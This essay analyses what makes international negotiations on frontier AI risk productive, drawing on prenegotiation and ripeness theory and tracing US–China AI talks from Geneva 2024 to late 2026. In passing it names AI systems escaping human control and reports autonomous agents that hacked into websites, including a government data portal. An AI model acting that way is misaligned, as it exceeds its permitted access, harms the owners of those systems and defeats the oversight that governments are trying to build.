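# What makes international negotiations on frontier AI risk productive

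## What happens before formal negotiation, and what counts as success

In international negotiations on frontier AI, governments try to agree on how to handle the dangers of the most capable AI systems. They began discussing these dangers together in November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and have since held summits in Seoul, Paris and India. People who have prepared talks on other dangerous subjects, such as nuclear missiles and the Middle East, tend to report that the hardest work comes before formal negotiation begins.

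### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because the most capable systems change over time, an agreement that names particular systems will soon be out of date.

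Several frontier AI risks extend beyond the country where a company builds a system. Criminals or states can misuse AI to help develop biological or chemical weapons, or to attack computer networks abroad. An AI system might also escape human control, and ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, notes that regaining control could be expensive. Armed forces that rely on AI for warning or targeting could misread each other in a crisis and escalate faster than their leaders can correct the mistake. Developers or governments that fear falling behind may cut safety work to save time. Bengio and colleagues find documented harms from some of the risks, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

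One government cannot remove these risks alone. It can regulate companies on its own territory, but it cannot regulate a laboratory in a rival state or recall an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the safety report by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Pausing alone is also unattractive. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such agreements might begin and end, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, an American pause much longer than that would probably give up the lead unless China paused too, and a Chinese pause would leave the more advanced American systems untouched.

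### Prenegotiation

Prenegotiation is the phase in which parties decide whether to negotiate, with whom, about what and on what terms. Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who worked on the Arab–Israeli talks of the 1970s, thought negotiation theorists started their accounts too late. Saunders's *The Pre-Negotiation Phase* (1984) divides the process of reaching a settlement into four stages, and only the last is negotiation itself.

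The parties first define the problem. They then commit to a negotiated settlement, which requires each side's leaders to judge that the present situation no longer serves them, that a settlement they could accept is available, and that the balance of forces permits a fair one. After that they arrange the negotiation by settling its objectives and procedures, and Saunders warns that this alone can take months or years.

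His best illustration is Henry Kissinger's flights between Israel and Syria in 1974. More than a week into the 35-day effort, reporters on the plane were amazed to hear that Kissinger was still discussing principles, with no text or map yet under discussion. Kissinger delayed the drafting on purpose. If it had begun before the parties had a shared idea of the settlement, arguments about wording would have hidden their disagreements over substance.

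Saunders wrote that negotiation is impossible until the parties share some definition of the problem. William Ury, a negotiation scholar, objected that Egypt and Israel made peace precisely because they defined the problem differently: Egypt cared about sovereignty and Israel about security, so each could give the other what it most wanted. Ury seems right that a shared definition isn't necessary, but Saunders also makes a weaker claim that still holds, which is that the definitions must overlap enough for the parties to be addressing the same issues. For example, one government might fear terrorists and another an accident in a rival's laboratory, but both could accept the same rule on reporting AI incidents.

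The political scientist I. William Zartman set the boundaries more exactly. For Zartman, in *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2008), prenegotiation begins when at least one party considers negotiating and tells the others so. It ends when the parties agree to formal negotiations or when one of them drops the idea. In between, Zartman finds seven functions, in no special order:

- Weighing risks. Leaving is cheap while nobody has promised anything, so the parties can speak more openly about their interests and find out where a concession might lead.
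- Weighing costs. Each party estimates what various agreements would cost it and what failure would cost. It measures both against its "security point", the value of what it gets with no agreement.
- Establishing "requitement", Zartman's word for the belief that the other side will repay a concession with a concession.
- Gaining support at home. The party that wants talks first also has reason to help build support for them inside the other country.
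- Comparing alternatives. The parties discard definitions of the problem that only one side could win, and keep a few that a negotiation could settle.
- Choosing participants. A small group agrees more easily, but omitting a major contender "may produce an agreement but not a solution".
- Building bridges from conflict to cooperation, through small tests of trust and temporary steps such as ceasefires or moratoriums on weapons tests.

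Zartman warns that moratoriums are more likely to come at the end of prenegotiation than at the start, because a moratorium takes away each side's chance of gaining an advantage on its own. A party that still hopes for such an advantage will refuse, and a refusal that early is not a sign of bad faith. By this reasoning, a government that opened AI talks by demanding a mutual pause in training would learn little if the other side refused.

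Zartman first published that chapter in *Getting to the Table* (1989), a volume edited by the political scientist Janice Gross Stein. Its case studies covered North American free trade, world trade talks, the Middle East and arms control. Pantev (2000), in *Negotiating in the Balkans*, quotes Stein's conclusion from five of them that prenegotiation generally set broad boundaries and identified the participants. In at least half the cases it also specified the agenda. Where it produced only a rough outline, it still reduced uncertainty by establishing what would not be negotiated.

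Stein's own case, the Middle East, shows how much this can matter. As Wakelin (2012) recounts in *Pre-Negotiations*, a student essay that draws on Stein's chapter, the first round in 1977 had a broad agenda and involved the United States, the Soviet Union, Egypt, Syria, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO), and it failed. A second round between Egypt and Israel, with the United States as the third party, postponed or dropped the most controversial issues and led to the Camp David summit of 1978. This approach had the drawback Zartman describes, because the PLO stayed outside. Saunders judged six years after Camp David that the Israeli–Palestinian conflict was back in the early stages, with neither side committed to a negotiated settlement.

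Early choices can also shape negotiations long after the people who made them have left office. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who contributed to the same 1984 volume as Saunders, observed that the Johnson administration had shaped the structure and even the outcome of both rounds of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union. The administration left office in January 1969, and the second round ended in 1979.

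Scholars disagree on whether all this counts as negotiation. Zartman treats prenegotiation as the first phase of negotiation, while Stein treats it as a separate process that gives the later negotiation its structure. Raymond Cohen, a scholar of diplomacy, limits the term to contacts that prepare a negotiation the parties have already agreed to hold. He worries that a broader definition would cover the whole history of a relationship. Pantev sees no proof that the dispute affects practice, which seems mostly fair, but it does affect what counts as prenegotiation. Cohen's definition excludes exploratory meetings between governments that have not agreed to bargain, even though governments decide at such meetings whether to bargain.

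### Mediation, bargaining range and arms control

Mediation is help from a third party that the parties accept and that cannot impose an outcome. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, counts it as negotiation with third-party assistance. Mediators have less power than their prominence suggests. Zartman (2008) explains in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* that their leverage depends above all on how much the parties need an agreement, which depends on how attractive their alternatives are. If both governments are comfortable without a deal, a mediator has little leverage.

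The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to having no agreement. If u_i(x) is the value that party i places on agreement x, and s_i is its security point (the value it places on having no agreement), the range contains every x for which u_i(x) > s_i for all parties.

Suppose two governments are discussing how many times a year to inspect large data centres. The first insists on at least four inspections because it expects the other to cheat undetected if there are fewer. The second will accept at most ten because each inspection exposes secrets. Both prefer any number from four to ten to no deal, so that is the range of possible agreements. If the second government would accept at most three, no number would satisfy both, and skilled negotiating would not help. Developing inspection equipment that reveals fewer secrets before the talks might help, because it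 could raise the second government's limit.

Parties can also miss an existing range of acceptable deals, or settle on a poor deal within it. The volume Saunders contributed to describes a classroom exercise in which pairs of students negotiate a police contract covering pay, holidays, patrol cars and several other issues. One pair reached a deal that was better for both the city and the police than another pair's, and the second pair did not notice the gains they had missed.

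Arms control includes more than treaties like those of the Cold War. In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* adopts this definition and includes measures against accidental war, though agreements are relatively rare even under a definition this broad. A hotline for one government to tell another that a runaway AI system is not a deliberate attack would therefore count as arms control, even though it limits no weapons.

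### A ladder of results

Arms control can mean anything from setting up a telephone line to destroying missiles, so success should be measured in degrees. Talks are productive to the extent that they move the parties to a higher level on the following scale and keep them there.

| Result | What exists at this rung | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular contact | Officials with authority meet on a schedule and know whom to call | A common view of the problem |
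| Shared facts | The parties accept the same description of capabilities and risks | A view on what to do about them |
| Stated norm | Governments declare what they will or will not do | Any means of carrying it out |
| Working procedure | Named people can carry out an agreed step and have practised it | A limit on what anyone may build or use |
| Binding limit | Governments accept an obligation to stay within a stated line | Knowledge of whether they do |
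| Observed compliance | Evidence shows that the parties keep the limit | Assurance that they will go on doing so |

The *International AI Safety Report* is an attempt to establish shared facts. More than 100 experts contributed, and it makes no policy recommendations. American academics helped write it, but the printed list of governments and organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel includes China and not the United States. The report is therefore incomplete as a common factual basis for those two governments.

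The standard example of a binding limit is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. Vaynman recounts that three months earlier, American officials met President Reagan with a list of unresolved issues, the first of which was how much verification to demand. It was sensible to debate how to check compliance before the treaty was signed, because a limit that nobody can check may be worth little. Pruitt describes the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel and the PLO as having settled the conflict for seven years, which shows why signature and compliance should count as separate levels of success.

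The ladder is a way to measure progress, and governments may skip rungs. A modest procedure that works can do more good than an ambitious norm. A higher rung is not always safer, either. Vaynman points out that an agreement may leave states worse off than no agreement if it is too weak to detect cheating or if its inspections expose military vulnerabilities.

The bottom rung has some value of its own. Saunders recalled that American officials in the 1970s ran an Arab–Israeli peace process partly because the process itself contained the conflict, which they did not expect to end. But Stein, quoted by Wakelin, warned that failed prenegotiation can teach the parties the wrong lessons about each other and make force look like a better option.

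### Necessary conditions and helpful ones

A condition is necessary if talks cannot reach a given result without it, and helpful if it makes the result more likely. Research on negotiation uses both ideas, sometimes for nearly the same thing. Zartman's theory of ripeness concerns when parties become willing to talk, and *Ripeness revisited* calls ripeness "necessary but insufficient" for negotiation to begin. Pruitt recasts the theory in terms of readiness, which each party has to some degree and which makes talks more likely as it grows. When a necessary condition is missing, negotiators have reason to wait or to work on that condition first, but if the condition is only helpful, they may just have reason to try harder elsewhere.

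Successful cases alone cannot show whether a second secret channel makes a settlement more likely. Pruitt studied three conflicts, in Israel and the Palestinian territories, South Africa and Northern Ireland. In each, the parties had at least two secret channels before formal talks, and all three conflicts ended in a settlement, at least for a time. In a hypothetical set of forty negotiations, ten succeed, all with a second channel. If 27 of the thirty failures also had one, talks with a second channel succeeded 10 times in 37, or 27 per cent. If only three of the failures had one, the rate would be 10 in 13, or 77 per cent. A researcher who studied only the ten successes could not tell which was the case. Pruitt acknowledges the method's limits and calls the result "speculative theory".

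Successful cases can still show that a condition is not necessary. In the Israeli–Palestinian and South African cases, the two sides met face to face and grew friendly. In Northern Ireland, they communicated through intermediaries for about nine years and much of the hostility remained, but they still reached a settlement. Friendly direct contact before formal talks is therefore not necessary, though it may well save time.

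Zartman's broadest claim, that prenegotiation is necessary, is close to true by definition if prenegotiation starts whenever a party considers talks and says so, because almost any negotiation will then have had one. His evidence is that in every case in Stein's volume, the negotiation would not have taken place without it. He denies that the claim is only a matter of definition, but he concedes that there are "no control cases" on a related question, whether existing international rules make prenegotiation easier. The claims worth testing are narrower ones about whether a particular task, such as fixing the agenda or agreeing on the participants, has to come first. Testing them means looking for talks that succeeded without the task and talks that failed even though it was done.

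## The US–China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before their governments had agreed on what the talks were for. The meeting achieved little, and two years passed before the governments decided to try again. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026. AI came up each time, but the two governments often gave different accounts of what the leaders had agreed.

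### Geneva, May 2024

According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Biden administration sent technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese government sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concludes that the talks went wrong because the two sides had expected different conversations.

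The delegations differed in expertise and purpose, and either difference would probably have caused trouble on its own. Diplomats can't say much about how a laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities, and technical experts have no authority to change export rules. The Americans had come to discuss the risks of advanced AI and the Chinese had come to discuss US export restrictions, so their definitions of the problem lacked the overlap that Saunders thought negotiation needed.

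Better-matched delegations might not have made the meeting productive. The obvious trade was "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its chip controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer notes that this idea had already failed in 2024, and thinks the United States should refuse it in 2026 as well. If the Chinese government mainly wanted chips and the American government would not ease its controls, technical experts on both sides might have had a better-informed conversation and still agreed on nothing. Preparation could at least have revealed this disagreement in advance. The governments could then have looked for a narrower subject that both wanted to discuss, or decided not to meet.

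Geneva falls just short of regular contact, the bottom rung on the ladder of results, because the two governments held no second meeting.

### The nuclear statement and the two-year gap

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. This was a stated norm, the third rung of the ladder, and the two governments reached it without regular contact or an agreed account of the facts.

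The norm covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could follow it while relying on AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has suggested building on it by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia. Sun has also suggested agreeing on "red lines" for AI in nuclear command and control systems, since Sun considers a total ban there unrealistic.

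*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter containing Sun's proposals, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear statement. This is hard to reconcile with Singer's judgement that the meeting brought no meaningful progress. The meeting may have helped by putting AI on the two governments' shared agenda, but the statement came six months later and might have been made without it.

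According to the newsletter, the two governments had no formal discussion of AI risks between the Biden-era talks and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a period it calls a freeze.

### Beijing, May 2026

Well before the visit, some prominent Chinese figures wanted the talks to resume. At the World Economic Forum in January, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving the official dialogue. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Shortly before the summit, the Chinese ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

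The American government had a more immediate worry about cyberattacks. Singer reports that frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. Singer also saw a change in China since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. If Singer is right, the Chinese government had more reason to discuss extreme risks and more people able to do so.

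Trump visited China from May 13 to 15. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

The American side was vaguer. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had made no formal announcement, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the dialogue in interviews. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes Trump's remarks on the flight home, which suggested that the leaders had barely discussed AI beyond cooperation on shared safety standards. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they had not discussed chip export controls at all.

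Bessent gave the planned talks on "AI protocols" more weight, counting them among the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. He said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Guo's description, as reported by Geopolitechs, was much broader. He said that two major AI powers should work together on the development and governance of AI. The two descriptions are compatible, but a dialogue about keeping models from criminals would need different officials and a different agenda from one about developing and governing AI in general.

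The summit produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI, according to The Next Web. It left the two governments with only a promise of regular contact, which is still below the first rung. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, though the Chinese government did not confirm that timetable. The talks began after about eighteen weeks.

### New York, September 20

Chinese officials said little as the talks approached. When reporters asked on September 7 about rumours of a meeting within weeks, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the answer in one sentence in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026).

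On September 20, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York for the eighth round of trade consultations between the two governments. The agenda included AI, tariffs and critical minerals. The Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), again covered AI in one sentence, reporting only that the teams had discussed it.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry went a little further, saying that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese report of the same briefing, adds that Vice-Premier He and Bessent led the dialogue. The word "first" is accurate only because the 2024 Geneva talks were not part of the trade consultations.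 It also reflects a change in who spoke for China, from foreign-policy experts in 2024 to the vice-premier in charge of the trade talks.

Bessent again gave the fuller account. UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, a Taiwanese report, says that he called the talks very successful and announced an agreement to set up an AI dialogue. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Greer said that the discussion of AI had not touched on American export controls. By the American account, neither the May summit nor the New York talks took up these controls, which the Chinese delegation had pressed at Geneva.

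### The Washington summit

Xi met Trump in Washington later that week, and this time both governments announced results on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry. The table compares the two accounts, and its last row gives later remarks by officials on global governance.

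| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
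| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Global governance | Dialogue must not drift towards it | The United Nations should be the main channel |

The two governments' accounts agree on the substance, which they did not in May. The most visible difference is in what they call AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". Either the Chinese government did not think it had agreed to the new name, or it saw no need to change its own statements. The difference in wording matters little as long as both governments mean the same technology.

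The disagreement over global governance is larger. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On September 28, a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. He said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments can hold bilateral talks without settling this disagreement, but it would become a problem if they wanted to extend an agreement to other countries.

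The new dialogue came close to the first rung, regular contact. It had two senior leaders, had met once and had a deadline for its next meeting. The incident channel was meant to reach the fourth rung, a working procedure, but was not yet close to it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, also wanted to know who would be at each end of the channel.

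The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, pointed out that if American agents got into sensitive Chinese systems in the same way, it was unclear how the United States would assure China that this was not a deliberate attack. Such a channel would let the United States send that assurance, though the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

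The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent set out what the American government wanted from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In May, he had spoken mainly of keeping models away from terrorists and criminals, but by November he was also describing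 dangers that the two governments could pose to each other.

If the governments compared testing methods, they could move towards the second rung, shared facts. They would then have some basis for judging whether a model that one laboratory called dangerous would also fail the other country's tests. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

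Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

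In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks together and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, 2026). The account doesn't mention military decisions, and the quoted phrase could equally refer to weapons or to a commercial system that escapes its developer. The account also doesn't say that Trump agreed. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that the understanding Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

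Bessent's wording leaves unclear how much human involvement would be required. Human involvement in "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing one target among many, while a rule for "major" actions might not. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than an opponent. If Liao is right, the answer would matter to them in particular, because having a human confirm every strike would slow them down.

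The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the 2024 nuclear statement because it would also apply to conventional forces. But it is a weaker commitment, and falls short of a stated norm, because only the American side has declared it. The Chinese government has publicly accepted a more general principle, human control of AI, which is harder to break because it is vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

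### From Shenzhen to the G20

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for November 27 and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. Their teams had already worked through the agenda, participants and topics in several rounds of online and in-person contact, which is more preparation than anyone has described for the Geneva talks.

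The officials may have held the round quietly or postponed it. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, and no result has become public. Both governments had promised an exchange in November. If the round did not take place, only the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen could count as that exchange. The dialogue would then have had one confirmed working-level session since the leaders agreed to it in May, which is weak evidence of regular contact.

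Trump and Xi have another opportunity at the G20 summit of major economies' leaders in Florida on December 14 and 15, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. On December 4, Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Reuters still expected Xi to attend the summit, according to a Moldovan report published the next day, PRO TV Chișinău's *Putin nu se duce la Trump*.

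## Judging whether the time is right

A summit gives leaders an occasion to talk but no reason to concede anything. Zartman's theory of ripeness is meant to explain when they have such a reason. Anyone preparing AI talks has to judge whether the leaders have one yet, and what is worth attempting if they don't.

### Stalemate, way out and catastrophe

According to Zartman's *Ripeness* (2000), warring parties often accept old, unchanged proposals because continuing the conflict has come to look worse.

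The process starts when each side tries to win by escalating and finds that it can't. The deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. Both then look for a way out. For this, each must believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to search for one too, but neither needs a particular solution in mind.

Whether a conflict is ripe depends on what the leaders believe. It isn't ripe if they don't see a deadlock, even one that is obvious to outsiders. Zartman counts it as a stalemate if the leaders feel trapped, even when their evidence is flimsy.

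In El Salvador's civil war, for example, the rebels launched their largest offensive in November 1989 and fought their way into the capital, but the popular uprising they had hoped for never came. The army could neither protect the country's elite nor crush the rebels. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, thought serious negotiation became possible at that point.

A recent, looming or narrowly avoided catastrophe can help because it gives the parties a deadline or a lesson, but Zartman doesn't consider one necessary. In South Africa, the government and its opponents negotiated from 1990 to 1994 more because both saw a disaster coming than because of current casualties. This precedent is encouraging for AI, whose worst harms also lie in the future.

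Even a ripe moment leads to talks only if someone notices it and acts, and it may pass quickly if one side regains hope of winning. Zartman also thinks that pain alone rarely produces a lasting settlement. Once talks begin, negotiators have to offer a future that both sides want, which he calls a "mutually enticing opportunity".

Pain can also make a party more stubborn. When Iran held American diplomats hostage from 1979 to 1981, its leaders took US pressure as further proof that they were right to resist, although the US government had assumed it would make them more willing to deal. American export controls could have a similar effect on China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

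### Readiness, one government at a time

Zartman treats ripeness as a property of the whole conflict. In Pruitt's version, each party has its own readiness, which depends on two things:

- Motivation to end the conflict. This grows when a party thinks it is not winning, and grows further when it thinks it is losing. Intolerable costs or risks also raise it.
- Optimism that negotiation will produce an acceptable agreement.

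Pressure from powerful outsiders can make parties more ready to negotiate, and strong enough pressure can push even pessimistic parties into talks. No outsider has that kind of power over both the United States and China.

Scoring each party separately helps show where the problem lies. At Geneva in 2024, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as academic. A better American proposal would probably not have helped much, but evidence that the danger was real might have.

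Pruitt also thinks exploratory contacts require less readiness than formal negotiation. Two governments could therefore be ready to compare their worries about AI long before they are ready to limit it.

It also matters what each side needs from the other. In South Africa, white leaders needed the African National Congress (ANC) to calm the townships and persuade foreign governments to lift sanctions, while the ANC needed white cooperation to create a democracy without a war it could not win. Pruitt calls this positive interdependence and thinks it makes direct and friendly contact more likely. In Northern Ireland, the Irish Republican Army had little to offer the British except an end to its attacks, and the preparation for talks was slower and less friendly.

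Keeping dangerous models away from criminals looks more like the South African case, because each government has laboratories that the other needs it to police. In a race for the most capable systems, by contrast, each government can mainly offer to stop doing something the other dislikes.

### Can anyone recognise ripeness in advance?

Critics, including the political scientist Marieke Kleiboer, charge that the theory is circular, since a moment counts as ripe if talks succeed and unripe if they fail. Zartman replies that researchers can look for stalemate, pain and a perceived way out before they know the result. He adds that the theory identifies the conditions talks need but does not predict when a ripe moment will arrive.

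This answers the charge as a matter of definition but is less convincing in practice. In June 1991 James Baker, the US secretary of state, visited Belgrade and concluded that Yugoslavia's leaders did not yet feel enough urgency for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the Bosnian peace, called this "a crucial misreading". If two experienced diplomats can disagree about the same moment even in hindsight, a government should be wary of anyone who is sure whether the time is right now.

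Governments sometimes negotiate to rest, rearm or please an ally. Zartman excludes such talks because they are not sincere, but he concedes that sincerity is hard to judge at the start. This leaves another loophole, because a defender of the theory could dismiss any unripe negotiation as insincere after it fails.

Quantitative tests help only a little. *Hurting Stalemate or Mediation?* (1999), by Moorad Mooradian and Daniel Druckman, which Zartman cites, tracked events in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh from 1990 to 1995 and compared six mediation attempts with a period of very heavy fighting in 1993 and early 1994. The mediation attempts had little effect on the violence, whereas the heavy fighting led to a ceasefire. This supports Zartman's argument, but the study covers only one war, and the ceasefire did not settle the dispute.

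Zartman also acknowledges that researchers have studied few if any conflicts settled early. This is a serious gap for AI, where the goal is an early settlement. Officials can at least guard against hindsight bias by writing down, before the talks, which signs they expect to see and what would change their minds.

### When racing still looks better than a deal

Unlike a war, an AI race can feel like success, because each new AI system looks like progress towards victory and the laboratories sell it. A simple model of the race helps to show whether it can hurt enough to make a deal attractive while both sides still hope to win.

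Suppose a government values racing at pV − rD and an agreement at sV − aD − c, where:

- V is the value of the prize, such as economic and military leadership in AI
- p is the government's estimate of its chance of winning the race
- s is its share of the prize under an agreement
- D is the damage from a disaster
- r and a are the chances of that disaster under a race and under an agreement
- c is the cost of the agreement, including inspections and lost secrets

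The government prefers an agreement if s is greater than p − [(r − a)D − c]/V. It will accept a share smaller than its chance of winning, and the more the agreement improves safety, the smaller that share can be.

The following figures are invented. In every row V is 100, D is 500 and c is 5.

| Government | p | r | a | Value of racing | Value of an equal split | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
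| One of two equal rivals | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −50 | 20 | Any share |
| Confident leader | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 65 | 35 | 0.8 |
| Leader who now fears the race more | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 35 | 35 | 0.5 |
| Leader who fears the race and the deal more | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 35 | 5 | 0.8 |

The equal rivals each have an even chance of winning and would still gain 70 from an equal split. A race can therefore hurt enough to motivate negotiation even while both sides hope to win, provided that both think the race is very dangerous and that a deal would make it much less so. The looming disaster gives them the reason to negotiate that a military deadlock provides in Zartman's theory.

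The confident leader refuses an equal split because racing is worth 65 to it and the split only 35. It would accept a deal that gave it at least 0.8 of the prize. Its rival might agree to that if it shared the leader's estimates, since with a 0.1 chance of winning it would do no worse under a deal that gave it nothing than by racing. But if the rival puts its own chance at 0.4, it will want a share of at least 0.3. The two demands add up to 1.1, so no deal can satisfy both.

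This may be close to the real situation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. When the leader sincerely expects to win and the follower sincerely expects to catch up, they have nothing to bargain over.

The last two rows of the table show how a frightening incident might affect the share the leader demands. If the incident raises the leader's estimate of the danger of racing from 5 to 11 per cent, the leader becomes willing to split the prize equally. If the leader concludes that AI would be nearly as dangerous under an agreement, it demands the same share as before. Advocates of a deal therefore have to show that it would reduce the danger, which is harder than showing that the danger exists.

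The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that both sides suffer equally from a disaster and that they can divide the prize, though nobody knows how to give a country 80 per cent of AI leadership. But it helps explain why governments might agree on small steps first. A warning channel does not change either side's chance of winning. With D at 500, reducing the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth 5, so even a government that is sure of winning should want a channel if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

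### The atomic bomb and the battleship

The Baruch Plan fits the case of a confident leader and a hopeful follower. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. It would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first.

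In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it went no further.

Neither government was in a stalemate. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many American officials expected this to last for years. The Soviet Union had its own programme and information from spies inside the American one, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. Soviet leaders had good reason to think that they could escape their weakness by building a bomb, without bargaining.

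The plan's terms were also unattractive to the Soviet Union, which would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. The same terms might have failed at a better moment, so the failure is consistent with ripeness theory but doesn't prove it.

Baruch presented the plan ten months after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so its failure is some evidence against the idea that a catastrophe will produce agreement. However, that catastrophe had happened to Japan, and each of the two negotiating governments could take it as a reason to want the bomb.

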